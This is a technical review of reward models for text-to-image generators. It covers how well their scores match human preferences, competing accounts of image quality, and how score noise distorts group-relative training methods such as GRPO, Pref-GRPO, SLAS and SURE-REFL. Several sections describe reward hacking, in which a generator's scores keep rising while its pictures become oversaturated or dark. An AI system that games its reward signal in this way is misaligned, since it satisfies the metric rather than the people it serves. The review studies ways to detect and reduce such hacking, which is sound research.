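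The pictures were renderings of real photographs that differed in tone and colour, whereas AI-generated images also differ in anatomy, composition and how well they follow a prompt. The models received ordinary image files rather than the view on a calibrated screen in a dark room. The study is best read as a counterexample to the idea that consistency implies validity, which would hold even if it ranked the models incorrectly.

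### The same gap in judges of text

A study of text reaches the same conclusion with far more items. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. LLaMA's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score (95% interval 0.15 to 0.41), and Qwen's had a correlation of only 0.340 (0.18 to 0.49). As in the photograph study, the more consistent judge's scores correlated less with human scores, although the intervals overlap here too.

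Neither noise in the judges nor disagreement between people can explain the low correlations. The judges' scores typically varied by less than half a point, and two annotators' scores correlated at 0.967 on average, which is very high for a task that includes open-ended writing. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average, but its low correlation came from ordering the answers badly, especially in mathematics, where the correlation was only 0.03.

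The two judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.275 and 0.340, but with each other at 0.531. If human-rated quality were the only thing the judges' scores had in common, they should have correlated with each other at only about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340). So most of their agreement came from something that people didn't count as quality, and a developer who used one judge to check the other would have been falsely reassured.

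### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Showing that a score measures quality requires comparing it with something outside the model, which for reward models is usually people's choices. Liu and colleagues measured how often several models give the higher score to the picture that people preferred. They used test sets from ImageReward, HPDv2 and HPDv3, plus GenAI-Bench, a collection of votes on pictures from different generators.

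| Reward model | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.2% | 74.0% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 62.7% | 79.4% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| HPSv2 | 65.6% | 82.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 63.8% | 83.1% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| HPSv3 | 67.0% | 85.4% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 74.8% |

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are all perfectly repeatable, but their average accuracy at predicting human preferences ranges from 65% to 75%. All four do clearly better than guessing, so their scores contain information about what people prefer. An accuracy of 75% is also closer to the maximum than it appears, because annotators disagree with each other and the best possible result is therefore well below 100%.

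The averages depend heavily on which test sets they include. HPSv3 beats ImageReward by 17 points on HPDv3 but by only 2 on ImageReward's own test set. HPSv3 was trained on other pairs from the HPDv3 collection, so part of its lead there probably comes from having learned from that collection's pictures and annotators. On GenAI-Bench, UnifiedReward is slightly ahead of HPSv3. In the HPSv3++ experiments, accuracy fell again on pictures from newer generators.

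Accuracy can also fail to show that a judge is unreliable, at least when the judge sees both pictures in one request. *Think Before You Score* (2026) found that such judges, especially the smaller ones, often changed their answer when the two pictures swapped places. A judge that reverses itself on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% on that pair. A judge with 75% accuracy might therefore answer consistently and be right about three quarters of the pairs, or it might be right about half the pairs and pick whichever picture comes first in the other half.

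A reward model's ranking can look much better than its accuracy on pairs. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between HPSv3 and human preference rankings. They also report a Kendall's τ of 0.82, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on about 91% of pairs, well above any of HPSv3's accuracies in the table. This is probably because the ranked items are whole generators, so errors about single pictures average out. A score can therefore be a good guide to which generator people prefer but a poor guide to which of two similar pictures is better.

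In the same comparison, the LAION aesthetic model, which does not take the prompt as input, reaches a rank correlation of 0.76, almost the same as ImageReward's 0.77. Much of what such rankings measure seems to be general attractiveness.

### Do different reward models agree?

Accuracy is a poor guide to how often two reward models agree. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 is right 67.0% of the time and PickScore 62.7%. With those accuracies, they could agree on anywhere from 30% to 96% of pairs, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 54%, barely more than the 50% expected if both chose at random.

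Few studies directly compare judges on the same images. The largest comparison is in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026), which used two general vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, to compare pictures generated from a full encoding of the prompt with pictures generated from a simplified encoding. Each judge could prefer either picture or neither, and the two agreed on 70% of about 300,000 pairs. Some of that agreement arises because both judges favour the full encoding. On one set of pairs, for example, they would agree 46% of the time by chance, given how often each gave each answer.

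*Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) tests this more indirectly, with ordinary reward models. It trains a small network to find promising starting noise for a generator, using one reward model as the target, then checks whether the resulting pictures also improve under the others. Improvements under HPSv2 and PickScore carried over more often than improvements under ImageReward.

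Differences in training may explain why PickScore and ImageReward disagree. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully generators follow prompts, PickScore mostly tracks aesthetic appeal. It learned from overall preferences, and its CLIP network is weak on details. ImageReward's annotators rated fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness separately, so its score puts more weight on the prompt. The two models can therefore disagree about a beautiful picture that leaves out half the prompt, even if each accurately reproduces the judgments it learned from.

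Agreement between scoring models wouldn't prove that they measure quality. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, are built on the same version of CLIP and can share its errors. Such shared errors can be large, as they were for Tiwari's two judges. Agreement would be most informative between models that use different networks and different annotators, compared pair by pair with people's choices.

### Three accounts of quality

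So far, "quality" has meant whatever people's choices have in common. At least three more precise definitions are possible, and they give different explanations of why a repeatable score might disagree with people.

On the first account, every picture has one quality value for its prompt, which people and models perceive with errors. On the second, each viewer has a fairly stable taste, so quality is a distribution over people, and a single number can only summarize the group. On the third, quality depends on the picture's purpose and context, so the same viewer can rank two pictures differently for different uses.

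| Who compares two pictures, and how | One value | Distribution over people | Purpose and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, twice, for the same purpose | Same choice, apart from noise | Same choice, apart from noise | Same choice, apart from noise |
| Two people, for the same purpose | Same choice, apart from noise | Lasting differences | Same choice, apart from noise |
| One person, for two purposes | Same choice, apart from noise | Same choice, apart from noise | Choice may reverse |

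Each account is described here on its own, but the second and third can both be true. Scores would be repeatable under all three accounts, so repeatability doesn't help us choose between them.

### Evidence for one value

Most reward models assume that each image has a single quality value. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* notes that the Bradley-Terry model treats a preference between two images as depending on the separate quality of each, not on any interaction between them. This assumption lets a reward model score an image on its own.

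Some evidence supports the view that a repeatable score measures quality. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyzed the votes in GenAI-Bench and found that the selected generators can be fully ranked without cycles, with Playground v2.5 beating each of the others in more than half of the votes. Under the other two accounts, cycles would be possible. For example, A could beat B for its colours, B could beat C for its detail, and C could beat A for following the prompt.

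Bradley-Terry requires more than an order, however, because for any generators A, B and C, the score differences from A to B and from B to C must sum to the difference from A to C. In the same analysis, several assumptions stronger than a simple order failed. Some of these failures could be due to chance, since the win rates are estimates. The order also applies to whole generators, and averaging over many prompts and voters can produce a consistent order even when the voters disagree about most individual pictures.

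*WorldScore* (2025) provides a second piece of evidence, from generated video. It asked ordinary raters about aesthetic quality and perceptual quality, and the two sets of answers were so highly correlated that it replaced both questions with one about which video was better. The correlation could arise because raters perceive a single quality, or because they form one overall impression and use it to answer every question.

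Agreement among annotators is weaker evidence that a score measures quality when the developers have selected for it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that HPSv3's training data leaves out the pairs where unconventional taste would show, because Ma and colleagues kept only the pairs with very high agreement from their own collection. Filtering for agreement makes the data look as if each picture had a single value, whether or not it does. In addition, nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old.

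### Evidence for a distribution over people

Average preferences are easier to predict than individual ones. This would be true if viewers had different tastes, but also if they all perceived the same quality with random errors, because averaging would remove the errors. A better way to distinguish these explanations is to test whether knowing who is looking improves the prediction.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected data for such a test in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026). About 200 people rated the aesthetic quality of 5,077 pictures from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, and each picture received around 15 ratings. The researchers trained a predictor, PAMELA, that uses the picture, its prompt and information about the viewer, such as age and experience with art. For a new viewer, it also uses a few of that person's ratings to find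 people with similar taste.

PAMELA ordered 66.3% of pairs the same way as the individual viewer, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, when tested on viewers whose ratings PAMELA hadn't trained on. Against the average ratings, PAMELA scored 68.0% and HPSv3 scored 67.7%. PAMELA's advantage was therefore 2 points for individuals but only 0.3 points for the average, as we would expect if viewers have lasting differences in taste. Training on ratings of pictures from this dataset may also have helped PAMELA, but it should have helped at least as much with the average.

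The effect is small and was measured with 27 new viewers. A one-value model achieves most of PAMELA's accuracy, so either people's tastes overlap a lot or PAMELA still misses much of how they differ. Telling which is true would require repeated ratings by the same people.

Some differences in taste may be differences between groups. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* trains a separate scorer for each community and tests it against that community's ratings. If quality depends on a group's taste, it would be a mistake to ask which of these scorers measures true quality, because each describes a different group.

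### Evidence for purpose and context

A single score combines several properties, and the purpose can change how much each one counts. Suppose picture A gets 9 for following the prompt and 5 for beauty, while B gets 6 and 9. With weights of 70% for the prompt and 30% for beauty, A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. With the weights reversed, B wins by 8.1 to 6.2. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) criticizes ordinary reward models for hiding this choice inside one number and replaces it with a weighted list of written criteria.

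Guo and colleagues tested scorers on images whose purpose conflicts with ordinary taste. They had a language model rewrite 300 everyday image captions to ask for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They compared a conventional picture made from the original caption with a picture that successfully followed the rewritten one. A scorer that accounts for the request should rate the second picture higher when given the rewritten prompt.

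In all three published examples, HPSv3 gives the conventional picture, which ignores the request, the higher score: 14.56 against 11.89, 10.43 against 6.50, and 11.56 against 0.17. If the model's predicted spread is left out, even the smallest margin implies that about 94% of people would prefer the conventional picture. HPSv3 also gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically get 10 to 15.

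This is strong evidence that HPSv3 doesn't adapt to an unusual purpose. It is weaker evidence against the one-value account, which allows the value to depend on the prompt. A better model could give a higher score to poor lighting when the prompt requests it, and still output a single number. The third account is a stronger objection to the one-value account when the prompt doesn't state the purpose. Someone who asks for "a dog in the snow" may want a greeting card or an illustration for a veterinary manual, and a reward model can't determine which from those words alone.

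Specialized scorers give some further support. *MIBE* (2026) evaluates pictures that must show several particular people or objects. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 agreed only weakly with human choices on these pictures. Where the references included people, ArcFace, a face-recognition network, agreed with 87.2% of the choices just by measuring how closely the faces matched. ArcFace does not measure beauty, but for this purpose people mostly wanted a good likeness.

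The same scorer also does better on some subjects than others. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared scores with human judgments in eight categories of prompt. ImageReward's τ fell from 0.55 for textures to 0.29 for positions in three dimensions, and PickScore's fell from 0.37 to 0.10. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.10 means PickScore orders only 55% of pairs as people do. *CARINOX* (2025) found that the best scorer changes with the category. But these results are better evidence about the models than about quality, because a model could fail on spatial prompts if it detects positions poorly, even if an image's quality has only one value.

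A similar doubt applies to *Social Reward* (2024), which uses feedback from Picsart, an online community for creative work. The LAION aesthetic model predicts 72.6% of choices on HPDv2 but only 55.3% in the Picsart data, and CLIP predicts 62.5% and 51.9%. The paper concludes that the community's preferences reflect a separate dimension of quality. Noisier feedback, or pairs of images closer in quality, would also lower both models' accuracy.

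One experiment could test all three accounts. The same people would compare the same pictures for two stated purposes, such as a children's party invitation and a horror novel cover, and repeat some comparisons a few weeks later. The repeats would measure each person's inconsistency. Differences between people beyond that level would support the second account, and choices that reversed with the purpose would support the third. Scoring the pictures with several reward models, with and without the purpose in the prompt, would then show which human judgments each model's scores match.

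## What score noise does when it trains an image generator

When a reward model compares two generators over hundreds of prompts, many of its errors on single pictures cancel out. During training, however, the generator changes after every batch of scores, so an error that favours the same kind of picture each time can gradually change what the generator produces.

### Group-relative training

Many recent methods for training image generators use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which began as a way to train language models. The generator makes several pictures for one prompt and the reward model scores them. Each score r_i then becomes an advantage:

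A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

An image generator removes noise in steps. GRPO methods add a little randomness to these steps, so the same prompt leads to different pictures. An update makes the steps that produced a picture more likely if the picture's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Subtracting the group mean suits scores learned from comparisons, because it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, which is less welcome because it discards the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose four pictures for one prompt score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284, and four pictures for another prompt score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The gaps in the second group are fifty times as large, but both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

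GRPO discards a large difference between the reward model's predictions for the two groups. If the margin in the Bradley-Terry formula is the score difference multiplied by 100, the model predicts that 57% of people would prefer the best picture to the worst in the close group, and almost 100% would in the wide group.

Suppose every score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.001. That error would account for about 60% of the variance in the close group but only 0.02% in the wide one. The generator would receive equally strong updates from both groups, even though it would be training largely on error in the close group and almost entirely on real differences in the wide one.

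### Random and consistent errors

The harm depends on the kind of error. Repeat noise might raise a saturated picture's score in one group and lower it in the next. In groups with scores as close as those in the first example, an error of 0.001 changes an advantage by about 0.9, but the average effect over 1,000 such groups is only about 0.03. Repeat noise therefore wastes updates but doesn't push the generator steadily in any direction.

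A consistent error doesn't average out. If the reward model always adds 0.0005 to the score of the more saturated picture, that amounts to an advantage of 0.45 in a group whose scores are close together and 0.009 in one whose scores are widely spread. After 1,000 close groups, the push towards saturation is as strong as it was at the start. HPSv2 has no random step, so its errors are at least partly of this kind.

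### Pref-GRPO

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "illusory advantage" for the large advantages that GRPO produces from tiny score gaps. They present it as a cause of reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the pictures get worse. FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, drifted towards an unnaturally dark style when they trained it on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward. When they trained it on HPSv2 scores, its pictures became severely oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160.

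Wang and colleagues derive that, if the gaps between scores are held fixed, the size of an update is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. But σ is usually small because the gaps are small, and then the two effects cancel. Updates for groups with close scores are therefore as large as updates for groups with clear differences, which is still a problem.

For the same reason, a small σ means little by itself. Multiplying all of HPSv2's scores by 100 would make σ 100 times as large without changing the training. Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2 has a smaller spread than UnifiedReward and led to hacking earlier, but this comparison can't support their explanation unless both models' errors are also known.

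Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think picks the better picture in each pair within a group. A picture's reward is its win rate, the share of the other pictures it beats. With eight pictures per prompt, there are 28 pairs, and computing the rewards takes 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates avoid the amplification because they spread out between 0 and 1 and so have a larger variance. However, their method still subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In both groups of the earlier example, ranking the pictures by score gives win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Even a judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would usually produce full-sized advantages.

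Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. In a group of eight, one outlier can get an advantage of up to 2.65 under ordinary GRPO, whereas with win rates the top picture in a consistent ranking always gets 1.53. If the extreme scores tend to belong to pictures that exploit a flaw, this limit could well slow the drift.

Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the reward model but converted its scores into win rates, which helps separate the effect of win rates from the effect of the new judge. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether pictures satisfy specific points in 600 prompts. GenEval checks objects, colours and positions with object detectors. Higher is better in every column.

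| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO beats training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, but converting those scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 of those points. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of 3.25 points. Most of the measured gain therefore came with the new judge. Wang and colleagues still call the switch to relative comparisons the key stabilizing factor, because their example pictures drifted toward darkness much less after the conversion. This can be true despite the small benchmark gains, since the benchmarks don't measure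 darkness.

In the reward-model comparison in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, the new judge, UnifiedReward-Think, agrees with people on 69.6% of pairs on average, compared with 72.8% for UnifiedReward. The new judge may still be better at the prompt details that UniGenBench tests, or its errors may be harder for a generator to exploit.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of noise by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10% during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, which is still well above the result of training on UnifiedReward's scores. The reversals were independent, so they mostly average out. The result therefore shows that the method tolerates random errors, but not that it resists a judge that consistently scores dark pictures higher. The 10% rate is also lower than the rate at which two human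 annotators disagree on both HPDv2 and ImageReward.

### Super-linear advantage shaping

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* changes the division itself. The method, SLAS, no longer divides by each group's standard deviation. It starts from the gap Δr between a picture's score and the group mean, and raises the size of that gap to a power:

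A = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1+γ)

When γ is above zero, large gaps gain influence relative to small ones. SLAS also divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from depending on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The table shows what this does to the two groups from the earlier example if they form one batch. The last row uses γ = 1, chosen only for illustration, and divides by the batch's standard deviation after squaring the gaps.

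| Rule | Close group: best picture | Close group: second best | Wide group: best picture | Wide group: second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Square the gap, then divide by the batch's | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 1.99 | 0.22 |

Using the batch's standard deviation makes the close group fifty times less influential, in proportion to its gaps. The power makes it 2,500 times less influential and also concentrates the wide group's update on its best and worst pictures.

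The power is less well supported than the new denominator. The paper derives it from a measure of distance between generators that permits larger changes where advantages are larger. The choice of measure assumes that large advantages are safer to learn from, so the derivation isn't evidence for that assumption. If real differences and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a real gap is the observed gap times a constant, which would be about 0.4 in the close group and almost 1 in the wide one. That supports trusting close groups less, but it multiplies every gap within a group by the same constant, so it doesn't support using a power. And if a picture has an extreme score because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, the power gives the flaw more weight.

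The experiments compare SLAS with DanceGRPO, a standard GRPO method for images, using the same reward, a combination of HPSv2.1 and CLIP. On the older and smaller generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, the GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with DanceGRPO and 0.53 with SLAS. The difference was larger on FLUX.1 Dev:

| FLUX.1 Dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
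| Before training | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| SLAS | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

SLAS mainly avoided the damage that DanceGRPO did. The generator trained with SLAS scored about a point higher than the untrained one on the first two tests and about a point lower on long prompts. SLAS also made the generator worse at counting, lowering its GenEval score from 0.74 to 0.64.

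SLAS did less harm than DanceGRPO even though it reached higher HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores during training, so weaker optimization is unlikely to explain its advantage. But the main comparison changes both the denominator and the power, so it doesn't show whether the power contributed to that advantage.

### When a wide spread is a good sign

*RewardDance* (2025), which studies larger reward models for image and video generation, treats a greater spread of scores during training as a good sign. This is reasonable up to a point. If a generator uses the same trick in every picture, the scores will probably be close together, so a wide spread suggests that this hasn't happened.

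But part of the spread between different pictures can be error. If DiNa-LRM's scores for a group had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, repeat noise could account for 60% of their variance, since its standard deviation is about 0.155 at the default noise level. Adding more noise before scoring would widen the spread and make the group less useful for training. A wide spread is a good sign only if each picture's score is stable, and even then a consistent error can produce some of the spread.

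### Cutting off uncertain rewards

SLAS uses the size of a gap to judge whether it is reliable. Other methods estimate the uncertainty of each reward and reduce the influence of uncertain ones. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* credits an earlier paper, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), with showing that weakening unreliable rewards can improve the training of image generators.

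A method that reduces rewards when the score is uncertain could improve the generator even if its uncertainty estimate is uninformative. Reducing some rewards also weakens training on the reward model, and because reward hacking tends to appear late in training, almost any weakening could help. A gain shows that the uncertainty estimate is informative only if the method beats an equal amount of weakening applied without it.

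In *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design*, Gadot, Gal and colleagues (2025) use an ensemble to decide which rewards to trust. They train a language model rather than an image generator. For each prompt, the language model writes a workflow that specifies the generator, its settings and further steps such as enlarging the picture. Making a picture with a complex workflow can take about a minute, so they train seven small text models to predict the picture's score from the prompt and the workflow alone. These models learn from scores given by automatic preference models.

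Each of the seven reward models learned from a different split of the data. The reward for a workflow is the mean of their predictions if the standard deviation is at most 0.08, and zero otherwise. This rule is meant to stop the language model from exploiting errors in individual reward models or drifting towards workflows that the reward models can't score reliably.

Under GRPO, setting an uncertain workflow's reward to zero can penalize the workflow instead of just ignoring its score. Suppose four workflows have mean predictions of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.65, and the models disagree about the last one. Without the cutoff, its advantage is 1.60, the highest in the group. With the cutoff, its advantage is −1.73, while the others get between 0.54 and 0.61. The language model learns to avoid the uncertain workflow, which a cautious developer may want, even though that workflow may be the best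 of the four.

To test the cutoff, Gadot and colleagues trained a version without it and used HPSv2 to compare the two systems' pictures on 500 prompts. The version without the cutoff won 45% of the comparisons, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Equal systems would each win about half, so this is some evidence that the cutoff helps.

Other results from the same test make the evidence less convincing. Versions with one, three and five reward models won 33%, 34% and 36% of comparisons against the full system with seven. Removing the cutoff did less harm than removing two of the seven models, yet going from one model to five raised the win rate by only three percentage points. Differences between training runs might explain this pattern, but the standard errors don't include them because they cover only the choice of prompts.

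The test also can't show that disagreement among the models identified bad rewards. A suitable control would set the same number of rewards to zero at random. Gadot and colleagues asked people to compare their system with other systems, and it did well, but they didn't ask people to compare it with the version that lacked the cutoff.

### Weighting rewards by predicted variance

SURE-REFL, the training method that accompanies SURE-LRM, uses SURE-LRM's predicted variance instead of a hard cutoff. This variance is somewhat higher for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. SURE-REFL passes the gradient of the reward straight back into the generator rather than using GRPO. At selected denoising steps, SURE-LRM scores the unfinished image in latent form, and the gradient changes only how the generator performs that step.

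The weight of each reward depends on its total variance V, which is the sum of the part set by the noise level and the part predicted for the individual picture. The reliability is ρ = 1/√V, and ρ̄ is its average over the samples scored at the same step. The weight is then

weight = base + λ × min(max(ρ/ρ̄ − 1, 0), cap)

Samples with average or below-average reliability get the base weight, and more reliable samples get extra weight up to the cap. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the generator can't lower its loss by changing V through the gradient. Ctrl-U's consistency penalty, by contrast, acts on the pictures.

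How much this changes the training depends almost entirely on the settings. Suppose two samples at a noise level of 0.4 have predicted variances of 0.07 and 0.24, which are close to the averages for the pairs people were most and least confident about. The noise level adds 0.33 to each, for totals of 0.40 and 0.57. With a base and λ of 1, the weights are 1.09 and 1, so the uncertain sample counts almost as much as the reliable one. Lowering the base to 0 changes the weights to 0.09 and 0, so the uncertain sample has no effect.

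Dividing by ρ̄ also has a drawback similar to GRPO's. If SURE-LRM's uncertainty is the same for every picture in a batch, they all get the base weight, whether that uncertainty is small or large. The method can therefore give one picture's reward more weight than another's, but it can't reduce the weight of a whole batch of unfamiliar pictures.

The paper compares SURE-REFL with several other methods on three generators, using HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore to judge the pictures. SURE-REFL has the best score in eight of the nine combinations of generator and scoring model. The table shows its HPSv2.1 and ImageReward results next to the results from training with DiNa-LRM.

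| Generator | HPSv2.1: before training | HPSv2.1: DiNa-LRM | HPSv2.1: SURE-REFL | ImageReward: before training | ImageReward: DiNa-LRM | ImageReward: SURE-REFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.338 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.282 | 0.299 | 0.329 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.292 | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

The full results list the same scores on Z-Image-Turbo as on FLUX.1-dev for LPO, one of the other methods, on all three measures. This is probably a copying error, so the full results call for some caution.

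During training with DiNa-LRM as the reward model, the reward keeps rising after the HPSv3 score has begun to fall. With SURE-REFL, the two rise together for longer, and the HPSv3 score peaks higher. Slower training alone would delay the fall without raising the peak, so weaker optimization doesn't fully explain the higher peak.

A better reward model might explain the difference between the two runs. They differ in the reward model as well as in the weighting, and SURE-LRM ranks pairs more accurately than DiNa-LRM even without using its variance. The main results include neither of two tests that would isolate the weighting. One is to train with SURE-LRM's scores and give every sample the same average weight. The other is to shuffle the weights among the samples at each step, which would keep the strength of the updates but remove the information about which rewards are reliable. If shuffled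 weights worked as well, the predicted variance would have contributed nothing.

### Reward models as judges of success

Several of these studies use reward models to judge whether training on a reward model went well. Using a different reward model as the judge is only a limited safeguard. After Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, its pictures scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, which rose from 6.13 to 6.20. But Wang and colleagues describe these pictures as oversaturated, and the generator's scores fell on both UniGenBench and GenEval. The three other reward models apparently share enough of HPSv2's biases to score the change as an improvement.

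GenEval is more independent because its object detectors weren't trained on people's preferences, but it doesn't measure whether a picture is too dark. Gemini's verdicts on UniGenBench were checked against five human annotators on 400 examples. They matched the majority 83% of the time, while agreement among the annotators was 92%. Errors at that rate would mostly make the difference between two generators harder to detect, unless Gemini tends to overrate one generator's style.

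The SURE-REFL paper has a human study in its supplement, but its main evidence on image quality and reward hacking comes from HPSv2.1, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3. Higher scores from all four could mean that the pictures are better, or that they have shifted towards biases the models share.
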